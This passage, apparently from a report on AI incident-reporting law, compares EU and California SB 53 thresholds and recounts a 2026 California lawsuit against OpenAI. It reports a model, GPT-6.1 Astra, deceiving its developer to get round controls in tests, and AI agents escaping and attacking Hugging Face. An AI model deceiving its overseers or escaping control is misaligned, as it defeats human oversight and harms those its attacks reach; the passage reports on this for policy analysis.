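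| EU code of practice | Yes, for stolen weights | Yes, if it amounts to a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days for such breaches |
| SB 53 | Not for weights, unless it leads to death or injury | Not for weights, unless it leads to death or injury | 15 days |

The 15-day reporting deadline shortens to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). SB 53 also makes harm from a catastrophic risk reportable, but only if more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or property damage exceeds a billion dollars. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A leak of trade secrets that ruined a company's investors would therefore probably not qualify.

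Another category in SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It requires no injury and is the part of the law closest to the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI found those problems in its own tests, some of which may have been designed to provoke such deception, so the category may not cover all of them.

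Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, according to a copy of the law published by Sidley. The public can't obtain the incident reports through the state's public records law. Officials may therefore learn of failures that never appear in a catalogue of incidents, although the state publishes anonymised totals once a year.

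Much can fall outside these definitions, including the attack on Hugging Face, from which nobody has reported an injury. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the suit also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigators. EconoTimes reports at least 80 alleged escapes.
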